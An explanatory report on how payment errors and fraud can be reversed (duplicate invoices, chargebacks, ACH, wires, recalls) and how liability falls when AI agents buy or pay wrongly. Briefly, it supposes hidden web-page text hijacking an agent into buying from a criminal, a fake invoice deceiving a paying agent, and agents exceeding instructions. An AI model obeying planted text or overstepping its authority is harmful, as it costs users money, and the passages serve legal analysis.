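# Reversibility as the precondition for corrective controls on AI agents

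## What must be true for a mistake to be corrected after the fact?

A corrective control is a procedure that repairs or limits harm after somebody has detected an error or fraud. Auditors distinguish it from preventive controls, which stop errors before they happen, and detective controls, which find the errors that got through. Organisations often use corrective controls when they ask suppliers for refunds, restore files from backups or dispute card charges. These controls depend on reversibility, meaning that somebody can still undo the harm, or make it good, when the organisation finds it. Correcting the actions of AI agents now depends on it too, because organisations have begun to let software take actions that once needed an employee.

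An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, the surrounding software reads part of that text as an instruction and carries it out, for example by running code, sending a message or making a payment. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and details such as the payee and the amount. The agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. An agent that can only read invoices may misread one, but it cannot pay one twice unless it also has a payment tool. As Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?*, permission to use a tool does not determine whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. An action counts as irreversible when nobody in the agent's organisation has the means and authority to reverse it.

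### Three types of control

A company might pay a $500 invoice twice because the supplier emails invoice 1042, hears nothing and emails it again. One clerk types the number as "1042" and another as "INV-1042". The accounting software blocks repeated invoice numbers, but these two differ, so both payments go out. Another common cause is a supplier that appears twice in the records. Most software compares invoice numbers only within a single supplier record, according to the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Paying vendors twice is a problem* (2022), so the supplier can be paid twice under the same number.

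The software's number check is a preventive control, and so is the rule that staff match every invoice to a purchase order before paying it. Comparing payments against the supplier's statement each month is a detective control, which lets somebody notice the extra $500. Asking for the money back is the corrective control.

Definitions of corrective controls vary more than those of the other two types. The examples in the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) are policy updates, follow-up monitoring and staff training, none of which would recover a lost $500. An auditing textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Types and Functions of Internal Controls*, adds procedures for recovering lost data or assets, as well as adjusting entries, which correct the books but leave the cash with the supplier. Qatar University's *FAQs* on internal audit define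 corrective controls as those that reverse a bad outcome or ensure that it does not recur. The glossary of the FFIEC, the body through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, also gives two aims, lessening the impact of an adverse event and reducing the risk of another, as reproduced in Shared Assessments' *Corrective Control* (2021). Preventing recurrence does not depend on reversibility, since a company can retrain its clerks whether or not it recovers the money. This section uses "corrective control" to mean repair, which does depend on reversibility.

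Auditors generally put prevention first. The 2025 revision of the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* emphasises preventive controls over the others, and Qatar University gives the usual reason, that prevention avoids the cost of correction. But when a control operates matters as much as its type. In an example from the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller, staff compare the purchase order, the invoice and the receiving record before the agency pays. This is a detective control, but if it finds a discrepancy, there is no payment to reverse. Correction becomes difficult only for errors found after the agency has paid.

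### Reversal, compensation and containment

Once the company notices the second $500 payment, it can respond in several ways. Reversal restores the earlier state, as when the bank cancels the payment before it goes out or the supplier returns the money. Compensation lets the payment stand and makes up for the harm in some other way, most often through a credit against the supplier's next invoice. Containment prevents further harm, in this case by merging the two supplier records or putting a hold on the invoice so that nobody pays it a third time.

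Containment is easy to neglect because it brings no money back. *Continuous Monitoring* (Ali, 2026), the city auditor's review of payments made by Richmond, Virginia, shows what happens without it. The auditor found three duplicate payments totalling $9,680.11 that had not yet cleared the bank. Staff voided them, but the payment system reissued all three the same day. Finance staff then learned that the system could not cancel an invoice once its purchase order had been finally closed, which is why the payments had gone out again. Staff voided them a second time and placed a manual hold on the invoices.

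Compensation can also go to the wrong party. One Richmond supplier noticed that the city's Public Utilities department had paid it $22,841.28 twice, and credited the second payment toward a bill that the Department of Information Technology owed. The city as a whole lost nothing, but Public Utilities had paid another department's bill and learned of it only when the auditors asked. An accounting entry between the two departments then corrected the error.

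### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, state three requirements for restoring a prior state exactly. First, a full record of that state must exist, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, whoever is acting must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's intervention. Third, no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They wrote these requirements for tool calls, as part of a five-class scheme for rating how far an action can be undone, but the requirements apply equally to a clerk's payment.

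The record can be missing even for money. The company's bank statement shows that $500 left twice, but staff can't tell that the second payment was a mistake without connecting each payment to an invoice and to goods that arrived. Richmond's auditors referred 204 suspicious invoices to the departments responsible. For 17 of them, worth $12,896.82, the departments' documents and explanations did not show whether the payment was a duplicate. *City Accounts Payable Audit* (2025), from the Council Auditor's Office in Jacksonville, Florida, found departments writing "cover letters" to act as invoices so that the financial system would process payments more easily. These payments are harder to tie to anything the supplier sent.

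The authority to reverse a mistake usually ends before the record of it does. The clerk can edit her company's ledger, but she cannot debit the supplier's bank account. Until the payment clears, the company may be able to void it alone, as Richmond did. Once the payment is final, it needs the supplier's consent or a court. An audit log does not supply the missing authority. As Waghmare and Sufi note, a log may satisfy the requirement for a record and neither of the others.

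The requirement about outside parties fails as soon as the payment arrives, because the supplier then has the money. The supplier may also have used it to pay wages or applied it to a different bill.

Under the strict test, a duplicate payment that has arrived cannot be reversed exactly, because a refund is a second payment in the opposite direction. This rarely matters for money, since one $500 is as good as another, and an accounts department would call the refund a reversal. The strict test is more useful when the company has sent out information, because a supplier who returns a misdirected document still knows what was in it.

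Restoration can do harm even when all three requirements are met. If the company removes the duplicate entry by restoring yesterday's copy of its ledger, it also loses today's genuine entries. Waghmare and Sufi tested the equivalent with text files. In each of eight constructed cases, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it later, and restoring the saved original erased the later edit. Eight cases is a tiny sample, but a larger one would hardly change the result, because restoring a whole file discards every change made since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that anyone claiming an action is restorable should check both that the mistake is gone and that legitimate later changes are still there.

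### Detection lag and the reversal window

The three requirements can stop holding within a day. Staff can cancel the payment while it is in the company's outgoing batch. After the bank has sent it, they depend on the supplier to return it, and if the supplier has gone out of business, there may be nobody to ask. The reversal window is the time after an action during which somebody can still reverse it. Detection lag is the time between an error and its discovery. Reversal can correct an error only if the detection lag is shorter than the reversal window by enough time to act.

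If the company's payment batch leaves at five each afternoon and staff reconcile the account once a month, the option to cancel won't help them. A duplicate will be about two weeks old, on average, when they first see it. The company can reconcile daily or hold payments for a few days before releasing them. Either measure narrows the gap between the deadline for cancelling a payment and the discovery of a mistake, even if the clerks make as many mistakes as before.

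Richmond's review shows the value of catching a duplicate before the payment clears. It found 27 previously unidentified duplicates, totalling $151,730.22. Three were the uncleared payments, and voiding them saved the full $9,680.11. The other 24 came to $142,050.11, of which departments had recovered $462 by the time Ali reported. The departments had only begun to ask for the money, and the city's administration undertook to pursue the rest, so it may well come back. But recovering it now depends on letters, credits and possibly lawyers, whereas the first three payments needed only a void and a hold.

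People who commit fraud deliberately delay its detection. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which insiders defrauded their own organisations. The median case ran for 12 months before detection, and the median billing scheme, a category that includes invoices from shell companies, ran for 14. Only 11% of the cases involved no attempt at concealment. The median varied widely with the method of detection, from 6 months when surveillance or monitoring caught the fraud to 24 months when the police notified the organisation. Of the victims, 56% recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss and 15% recovered all of it.

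These numbers need some care. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had recently investigated, so the sample contains few small frauds and, by design, no honest mistakes. Unlike an embezzler, a supplier who wants next year's business has a reason to return a duplicate payment. The survey also found that median losses rose from $40,000 for frauds caught within six months to $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Most of that increase probably came from thieves continuing to take money, rather than from losses becoming harder to reverse. The loss from a single duplicate payment does not grow before someone finds it, but the loss from a faulty rule that duplicates one invoice every week does. Detecting that kind of error early makes it possible to stop further losses as well as recover earlier ones.

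### Calculating what stays lost

Residual loss is the loss that remains after the organisation has tried to correct its errors. A simple formula gives its size:

residual loss = error rate × value handled × (1 − share caught in time × recovery rate)

The product of the first two terms is the value at risk, which is the money that goes wrong. The share caught in time is the fraction of that value that somebody detects within the reversal window, and the recovery rate is the fraction of the caught value that comes back. The product of these two fractions is the fraction repaired, and the rest is lost.

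In a hypothetical example, a company makes 10,000 payments of $500, totaling $5 million. If 0.5% of the payments are wrong, 50 payments worth $25,000 are at risk.

| Share caught in time | Recovery rate | Recovered | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | $21,375 | $3,625 |
| 90% | 20% | $4,500 | $20,500 |
| 20% | 95% | $4,750 | $20,250 |
| 0% | any | $0 | $25,000 |

Because the two rates multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. With a recovery rate of 20%, a company that caught every error immediately would still lose $20,000 of the $25,000. Unless it could recover more, it could reduce that loss only by making fewer errors. To keep the loss at the first row's $3,625 after moving from a channel where most of the money can be recovered to one where only 20% can, the company would have to cut its wrong payments from 50 in 10,000 to about nine.

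The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. It counts every error caught late as lost, although a willing supplier may refund a duplicate payment long after the bank's own window has closed. It also assumes that errors are of average size, which was not true in Richmond. The 50 duplicates Ali identified there came to $5,759,563.64, and 88% of that was a single wire transfer of $5,092,722.08 that the city had processed twice. The city recovered about 98% of the total, but only 79% excluding that wire. When a few large payments account for most of the risk, last year's recovery rate is a weak guide to next year's.

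The error rate is uncertain too. Ali cites published estimates that 0.08% to 2% of an organisation's disbursements are duplicate or erroneous, while the Washington State Auditor's Office puts the lower limit for duplicates at 0.8%, ten times higher. The invented 0.5% falls between the two lower limits. Auditors found that Richmond's duplicates amounted to about 0.11% of the $5.4 billion it paid out over two years, but they followed up only 204 of the 5,249 invoices that matched their search criteria, so the true rate may be higher. An organisation that has not measured its own rate has to guess the first term, and can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

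The cost of each reversal adds to the residual loss. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that pursuing one duplicate payment takes $40 of staff time. The company in the example catches 45 wrong payments in time, so it spends $1,800 pursuing them. At a 95% recovery rate it gets back $21,375, and the cost is small by comparison. At 20% it gets back $4,500, and the cost is two-fifths of that. Some organisations hire specialist firms that charge a contingency fee, as the Washington State Auditor's Office describes. The organisations pay nothing up front, but the fee comes out of the money recovered and so lowers the effective recovery rate. Journal of Accountancy's *Preventing fraud with internal controls* claims, without offering data, that recovery after fraud generally costs an organisation more than the fraud itself took. The cost of recovery can also be high relative to small errors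 that involve no fraud. One of the balances still outstanding in Richmond was $52, at the fire department, and at $40 an attempt a full refund would leave the city $12 better off.

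## How are card payments and bank debits reversed?

How much of a mistaken payment the payer can recover depends heavily on the payment method. Card payments and bank debits are among the easiest to reverse, because the payer's bank can often take the money back without asking the recipient. The company that paid its supplier twice had no authority to debit the supplier's account, whereas a merchant agrees to such reversals in advance by accepting the card network's dispute rules when it starts taking cards.

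### How a card dispute proceeds

A chargeback is the forced return of a card payment. Suppose a customer pays $500 by card for a chair that never arrives. She complains to the bank that issued her card (the issuer), which may provisionally credit her account while it investigates. If the complaint seems valid, the issuer files a dispute through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, with a code for the reason. The issuer takes the $500 back from the merchant's bank (the acquirer), which then takes it from the merchant and usually charges a fee.

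The merchant can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence, such as a signed delivery record. Visa is piloting a tool that writes these responses with generative AI and predicts the merchant's chance of winning. An issuer that is not persuaded by the evidence can dispute the charge again. If neither bank concedes, the network arbitrates and generally charges the loser a fee. The networks set a deadline for each stage, which varies with the type of dispute, and a party that misses one normally loses.

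US law gives consumers separate rights against their own bank. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The credit card rules below come from *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) with its official commentary. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve, explains the debit card rules.

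| | Credit cards (Regulation Z) | Debit cards and electronic transfers (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's notice | In writing, within 60 days of the first statement showing the error | Orally or in writing, within the same 60 days |
| Bank's deadline | Two complete billing cycles, and never more than 90 days | 10 business days, or 45 days with provisional credit; 90 days for point-of-sale debit purchases, foreign transfers and new accounts |
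| Money in the meantime | Consumer may withhold the disputed amount | Provisional credit if the bank takes longer than 10 business days |
| Goods that never came or were not as agreed | Covered | Not on the list of errors |

If a chair bought with a debit card never arrives, Regulation E does not require the bank to treat that as an error, but the cardholder may still win a chargeback under the card network's rules.

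Because the 60 days run from the statement, the reversal window depends on when in the month she bought the chair. If the issuer sends the statement on 31 May, her notice must reach the issuer by 30 July, which is 88 days after a purchase on 3 May and 61 days after one on 30 May. The rule therefore allows for a detection lag of up to a month, since a charge can take that long to appear on a statement.

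The credit she receives also becomes final once Regulation Z's investigation period ends, so the issuer cannot take the money back even if it later obtains proof that the chair arrived. The CFPB's commentary allows an exception for double payment. If the issuer credits $100 and the merchant later refunds the same $100, the issuer may withdraw its credit.

Under Regulation E, a bank must treat a disputed transfer as unauthorised unless it can prove that the transfer was authorised. A bank that finds no error may take back any provisional credit it gave, but it must tell the customer and honour her cheques for five business days without overdraft fees. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks giving provisional credit late, without the interest owed, or not at all.

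### Who bears the loss after a chargeback

A chargeback puts both sides back where they started if the merchant never sent the chair, but not if the chair arrived as ordered and the customer has no use for it. In the hypothetical figures below, the chair cost the merchant $300, and the merchant can resell it as new if it comes back.

| What happens | Customer | Merchant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
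| The charge stands | −$500 | +$200 | −$300 |
| She wins a chargeback and keeps the chair | $0 | −$300 | −$300 |
| She returns the chair for a refund, and the merchant pays $40 for shipping | $0 | −$40 | −$40 |

The chargeback moves the loss from the cardholder to the merchant, but together they are still $300 worse off. Their combined loss falls only when the chair is returned. A cardholder can therefore recover 100% of the money while someone else bears a large remaining loss.

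When a card payment is reversed, the issuer credits the consumer but in practice the merchant bears the loss, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin. Merchants with high chargeback rates also risk penalties or losing the processor that lets them take cards.

Some customers exploit this by disputing purchases they made and received, which the industry calls friendly fraud. It is hard to measure because customers who received their purchases can send the same notice as customers who did not. Issuers also have limited means of telling them apart. When a customer claims that she never made a purchase, the issuer may compare the delivery address with her home address and ask for a signed statement. It may not require her to sign under penalty of perjury or automatically reject the claim because she has not filed a police report.

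### Reversals and returns on the ACH network

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the network US banks use to exchange batches of payments, including payroll and bills. A sender can push money into an account (a credit) or, with the account holder's permission, pull money out (a debit). Nacha, which writes the network's rules, distinguishes a reversal, which the original sender starts, from a return, which the receiving bank starts.

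A sender may reverse a payment only for certain errors, which Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* lists as duplicates, wrong recipients, wrong amounts, debits dated too early, credits dated too late and some payroll payments to departing employees. The reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement, the day on which the banks exchange the money. Even then, Nacha's guide for senders, *RMAG Originator Essentials*, notes that the receiving bank need not process it. The bank may also return the reversal if the account is short of funds. Failing to fund a batch of payments does not count as an error, so a company cannot use a reversal to avoid paying for a batch it has sent.

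The duplicate $500 invoice qualifies for reversal, but only if the company finds it within five banking days, usually a calendar week. If payments go out evenly through the month and staff reconcile the account only at month's end, just under a quarter of the duplicates will still be reversible. If the company made $25,000 of wrong payments and recovered 95% of those still within the window, it would lose about $19,500 unless suppliers chose to return the money.

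After the window closes, the company's bank can still ask the supplier's bank to send the money back. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, it has been able to ask for any reason since October 2024, but it must cover the other bank against losses from complying. The supplier's bank may refuse but must answer within 10 banking days.

If a consumer signs a statement that a debit was unauthorised, the receiving bank can return it for about 60 calendar days after settlement. For a business account, the bank must return it by the second banking day. After these deadlines, the receiving bank can still claim against the sender's bank, which guarantees that every debit it sends was authorised. Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims* allows these claims for up to two years for a consumer account and one year for a business account. The sender's bank can contest the claim, so the money may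 not come back.

The sender's window is short partly because the sender has the payment file and can check it for mistakes. A reversal also takes money from someone who may have begun to spend it, and Nacha tightened the rules in 2021 to deter that kind of harm. A consumer may not see an unauthorised debit until the monthly statement arrives. Regulation E makes her bank liable for errors she reports within 60 days of that statement, so the bank needs a way to recover what it pays her. The ordinary return window starts at settlement and can close before her reporting deadline. Nacha's guarantee therefore covers every unauthorised debit within 95 days after the first one settles, which allows time for a monthly statement and the 60-day reporting period.

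Regulation E does not protect business accounts, including those that organisations let AI agents use. If an agent gives a company's bank details to a fraudster who then debits the account, staff have two banking days to notice before they must rely on a contested claim. Payments the company sends are harder to challenge. Goodwin explains that a payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it, if the bank followed in good faith a reasonable security procedure that it had agreed with the customer.

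Nacha also treats deception differently from theft. A payment is unauthorised if a criminal breaks into the company's account and sends it. If the criminal poses as a supplier and persuades an employee to send the money, the payment is authorised "under false pretenses". If the receiving bank suspects a payment, it may return it within two banking days but does not have to. A payment would presumably also count as authorised under false pretenses if a fake invoice deceived an AI agent that had permission to pay suppliers.

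### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

In July 2026 Visa (2026) announced live purchases across Europe in which AI agents chose products and paid independent merchants within limits set by the cardholder. Some of these purchases will be wrong, and how much the user loses can depend on whether the law treats them as unauthorised. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a consumer who reports an unauthorised charge in time typically loses at most $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card.

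A purchase that the user never wanted is probably still authorised under Regulation E if she gave the agent access to her account. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. She provided the credentials and defined the task, so the agent arguably had her authority to make the transfer. Goodwin concludes more firmly that a consumer who hands over her credentials is responsible for what the agent does, even beyond its instructions, until she tells the bank that she has withdrawn permission.

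Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, sees more risk for banks than Goodwin does and warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The warning is worth taking seriously because the rule on handing over credentials assumes that the consumer gave them to another person, and a court might decide that software is not a person. The bank also bears the burden of proof, and it may have no record of what the consumer told her agent. Purchases by a hijacked agent are harder still to classify. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to buy from a criminal's shop, the consumer willingly gave access to the agent but not to the criminal. On balance, Goodwin's reading seems likelier than Lande's when an agent merely misunderstands its user, but much less certain when an attacker controls the agent.

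Credit cards give the consumer somewhat more room to dispute a purchase. Under Regulation Z, a charge is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. But the consumer can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. A merchant that ships exactly the filter the agent ordered has delivered as agreed, so she would have to refuse the parcel and argue that she never accepted it, which is a question of state law. If the agent booked a flight, there is no parcel to refuse. She also cannot use this ground to complain about the quality of something she accepted.

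Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's instructions but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make the connection. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Neither regulation settles that argument, so it would be decided case by case under the general law of agency and contract. The likely defendant is the company that provides the agent.

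### The card networks' rules for agents

The card networks have moved faster than lawmakers. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants verify agents. As FBT Gibbons describes it, the agent presents cryptographic signatures that show the network has approved it and identify the consumer it represents and the payment credentials it is using. The protocol acts as a preventive control by rejecting purchases outside the consumer's limits before the payment goes through. The transaction record also gives the merchant evidence for a later dispute.

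Visa then added AI agents to its operating rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the change to 18 April 2026. Companies that provide agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce her limits and keep transaction records, according to Goodwin. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a clause making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Network rules cannot remove a consumer's rights under Regulations E and Z, so the clause matters most where those rights do not apply. A provider that follows Visa's rules will probably avoid the network's fines, Goodwin notes, but a user can still sue it for exceeding her instructions.

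Mastercard runs separate agent programmes, but FBT Gibbons found that its public processing rules did not mention agents as of April 2026. Without specific rules, banks must fit agent purchases into categories designed for people. Cardholder-initiated payments are designed for customers who are present to authenticate them. A merchant-initiated payment, such as a subscription renewal, must link back to an earlier payment that the customer authenticated. An agent told to buy a product when its price drops may act weeks later, at a shop the customer has never used, so the purchase fits neither category. Disputes have the same problem, since TinyFish found no agent-specific reason code in either network's public dispute guides.

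The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has committed to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents on its network. American Express would be compensating the user for a mistake it did not make, and the user would not have to prove that the purchase was unauthorised.

Regulators have said little so far about purchases made by AI agents. According to FBT Gibbons, the CFPB had not directly addressed purchases that fit an agent's settings but not the consumer's expectations. In August 2025 the agency asked for comments on the related questions of who may access a consumer's financial data as her representative and whether that representative should owe her a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in her interest. Chargeflow (2026), which sells chargeback software, says no law written for agent purchases is in force in the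 US, the EU or the UK. In June 2026 US Representative Bill Foster was still asking whether there was enough legal certainty about agent payments that go wrong, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

None of these arrangements helps a user whose agent pays by a final bank transfer or in cryptocurrency.

### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

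An older model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, does deal with automated buying. Most US states have adopted it, and it defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 10 covers errors in electronic messages between the parties to a transaction, and West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* reproduces it as state law.

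The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual cancel an order that she made by mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must promptly report the error, return or destroy what she received as the other party reasonably instructs, and not have used or benefited from it. A seller can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen but cannot remove the right by contract.

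The rule helps a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's order form, but not one whose own AI agent makes that error. The drafters limited this right to human mistakes and left errors by the programs mainly to the ordinary law of contract and mistake. Other sections make the buyer's position harder, because a contract can form between two programs even if no person knew of its terms, and an order from a computer that somebody programmed to buy stock counts as that person's order.

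Another part of section 10 might help the buyer more. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error that the procedure would have caught. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed mandates that tie a purchase to the limits the consumer set. If a merchant agreed to check the mandate but shipped an order outside the limits without checking, the consumer could argue that section 10 lets her cancel. A court might disagree, since the section concerns errors in transmission, and an agent's bad decision can be transmitted without error.

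Even if the section's other conditions are met, a buyer can't cancel after benefiting from the purchase. The drafters give information as an example. A buyer who orders a report by mistake can send back the file, but she can no longer cancel once she has had access to it, because she has already had the benefit.

### Merchants and consumers

Merchants expect agent purchases to increase their losses. Goodwin warns that customers who dislike what an agent chose have an incentive to report a failure of delivery or acceptance. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass this risk to the agent's provider, but small ones usually cannot. Chargeflow argues that merchants are the most exposed because they remain responsible for the sale and pay the chargeback fees whether the agent or the customer made the mistake. Better evidence could help merchants, but Chargeflow says most records of what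 the customer agreed to still do not reach them automatically.

Banks also worry about the volume of disputes. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* reports a warning from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, that widespread agent mistakes could overwhelm the dispute system. Chargebacks911 and Chargeflow both sell dispute services, so they gain from such fears. Still, a fault in a popular agent could produce thousands of similar bad purchases in a day, whereas a person who misreads a listing makes only one.

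The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments* reports that consumer advocates took part in the roundtable behind the white paper, but the paper is the banks' own publication. Consumers' interests differ from merchants' because consumers want to keep the right to dispute a charge through their bank. The alternative is a claim against the company that provides the agent. Most online services require arbitration and bar class actions, so few people would pursue such a claim over a $60 filter.

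## Can a completed bank transfer be called back?

A company that pays a supplier by wire does not have a cardholder's right to dispute the payment. Once the transfer is complete, the company can get the money back only if the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates, or if a court orders it. Banks and lawmakers deliberately made completed transfers final.

Finality lets recipients rely on the money. A seller who receives a $40,000 wire from a buyer it has never dealt with can ship the machine as soon as the money arrives, because the buyer cannot cancel the payment the next day. A seller who feared a reversal would have to wait, or charge more to cover the risk. Finality also protects banks from one another's failures. If the seller's bank let the seller spend the $40,000 before the buyer's bank had paid, and the buyer's bank then collapsed, the seller's bank would bear the loss. Central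 banks remove this risk by moving the money at once between the accounts the two banks hold with them. But a transfer is final regardless of why the payer sent it, so finality also protects recipients who have no right to the money.

### When a US transfer becomes final

The Federal Reserve runs two such systems, Fedwire, used mainly for large payments, and FedNow, used for instant ones. Regulation J governs both (eCFR, *Collection of Checks and Other Items by Federal Reserve Banks*). Under either system, the Federal Reserve has paid the recipient's bank when it credits that bank's account or sends that bank the payment order, whichever comes first. According to the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, the credit is "final and irrevocable when made" and ordinarily comes shortly after the sender's order arrives.

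On FedNow, once the recipient's bank accepts a payment, it must make the money available to its customer immediately. In the commentary's example, a bank that accepts a payment at 10 a.m. and releases it at 5 p.m. has broken the FedNow rule, although it would have met the ordinary standard of releasing electronic payments by the next business day. A bank with reasonable cause to suspect fraud may ask for more time before it accepts a payment. Otherwise the recipient can move the money as soon as it arrives. A company that finds a duplicate ACH payment after three banking days can still reverse it, but on FedNow it would probably have lost that option within seconds.

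Some claims to the money survive after a payment is final. The Federal Reserve notes that completing a payment does not affect legal process, claims by third parties, or its own right to recover a mistaken payment under the law of mistake and restitution, which usually requires people who receive money by mistake to return it. The company that paid its supplier twice can therefore sue for the second $500, but the supplier already has the money, and the company has to win it back.

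### Cancelling a payment that a bank has accepted

The detailed rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have enacted and that Regulation J incorporates. Under section 4A-211, a sender can cancel a payment order if the notice gives the bank time to act before it accepts the order. After acceptance, cancellation requires the bank's agreement unless the payment system's rules allow it without that agreement. If the sender's bank has already passed the order to another bank, cancellation also requires the second bank to cancel.

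Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, the payment can be called back only on one of a few grounds, even if the bank agrees. Payment systems may not add to these grounds through their rules.

| What went wrong | May the recipient's bank agree to cancel? |
|---|---|
| Someone sent the payment without the customer's authority | Yes |
| The company paid the same invoice twice | Yes, as a duplicate |
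| A mistyped account number sent the money to a stranger | Yes, because the stranger was not entitled to it |
| The company sent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 | Yes, because the payment exceeded what the recipient was entitled to |
| The buyer changed its mind about a purchase | No |

If an AI agent orders the wrong part and pays for it by wire, the payment probably belongs in the last row. Assuming the order binds the company, the seller was entitled to the price, so the seller's bank could not cancel the payment even if it were willing. The seller could still refund the money. A payment to a criminal posing as a supplier is easier to fit under one of the grounds, since the company owed the criminal nothing.

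A recall is only a request, and section 4A-211 does not oblige the recipient's bank to grant it, even when the sender has a valid ground. The bank would have to recover the money from its own customer, only as far as the law of restitution allows, and may be unable to collect if the customer has spent it. Article 4A therefore makes the sender liable for the bank's losses and legal fees if the bank agrees to a cancellation, even if the attempt fails. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises fraud victims to ask their own bank for a recall and a letter of indemnity, in which one party promises to cover another's losses.

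Corrections can also go wrong, as when Richmond's payment system reissued the duplicates that staff had voided. BankersOnline's *Phil & Kathy's Inc. v. Safra National Bank of New York* describes a company whose bank, Harris Trust, tried two ways of fixing one faulty $1.5 million wire. One was to ask the recipient's bank, Safra, to amend the original order. Safra did so, and the recipient ended up with $3 million. The company sued Safra for the extra $1.5 million and lost at trial and on appeal. BankersOnline advises choosing one method of correction and sticking to it.

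A bank sometimes bears the loss from a mistaken transfer. If a company and its bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the company follows it but the bank does not, the company does not have to pay for an error that the procedure would have caught. The official comment on this rule, reproduced in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*, gives as examples a wrong account number, $1,000 sent as $1,000,000, and an order sent twice. The bank then has to recover the money from the recipient.

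### Instant payments in euros

European instant payments work similarly. Under the SEPA Instant Credit Transfer scheme, which the European Payments Council manages, money reaches the recipient's account within ten seconds at any time of day. The sender's bank can request a recall within ten banking days for a duplicate or technical error, and within 13 months for fraud. The recipient's bank has 15 banking days to answer and may refuse, for example because its customer objects or the account is empty. A criminal can empty the account within minutes, so a fraud recall may fail even if it is requested well before the deadline.

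Europe differs more from the United States in what happens before the payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the recipient's name against the account number and warn the payer if they do not match. In the United States, Article 4A lets the recipient's bank rely on the number alone, even if the name belongs to somebody else, unless it knows about the mismatch. An American company that mistypes an account number may therefore not learn of the mistake until its supplier complains. A customer that is not a bank can avoid paying for such a transfer unless its bank proves that it had given the customer notice of the rule.

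### How often do recalls work?

Banks rarely publish the results of their recall requests. The best US figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which tries to freeze the proceeds of fraud through its Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If a victim's complaint meets the FBI's criteria, staff send the transaction details to a contact at the recipient's bank and ask it to freeze the account. For transfers abroad, they work through the US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives the totals, and the FBI's description of the domestic process gives the figures for transfers within the US.

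| 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833.0 million | $507.0 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331.0 million | $172.0 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,163.9 million | $679.0 million | 58% |

The two documents agree. The domestic and international incident counts add up to the published total, and so do the amounts frozen. The FBI does not give the amount of attempted theft for international cases, so the figure here is the total minus the domestic amount.

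The 58% is the share of money frozen, not the share returned to victims, although the FBI calls its domestic 61% a "Recovery Rate." A freeze stops the criminal from withdrawing the money, but somebody must still return it to the victim. That takes longer if several victims paid into the same account, or if prosecutors have to ask a court for the money. In one case in the annual report, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to an account that fraudsters were using to collect stolen money. The originating bank issued a recall, but federal prosecutors also filed a forfeiture action, a lawsuit to seize stolen funds.

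The cases are also far from typical. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and fewer than four in every thousand went through this process. The average domestic case involved about $233,000, compared with an average loss of $20,699 across all complaints. The money frozen equalled about 3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, where there is often no bank to ask for a freeze, but the frozen money was still only about 7% of the remaining $9.5 billion. Most likely, a freeze works more than half the time for large transfers that victims report promptly, and no freeze is attempted for most victims.

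### What happens to the money while the victim waits

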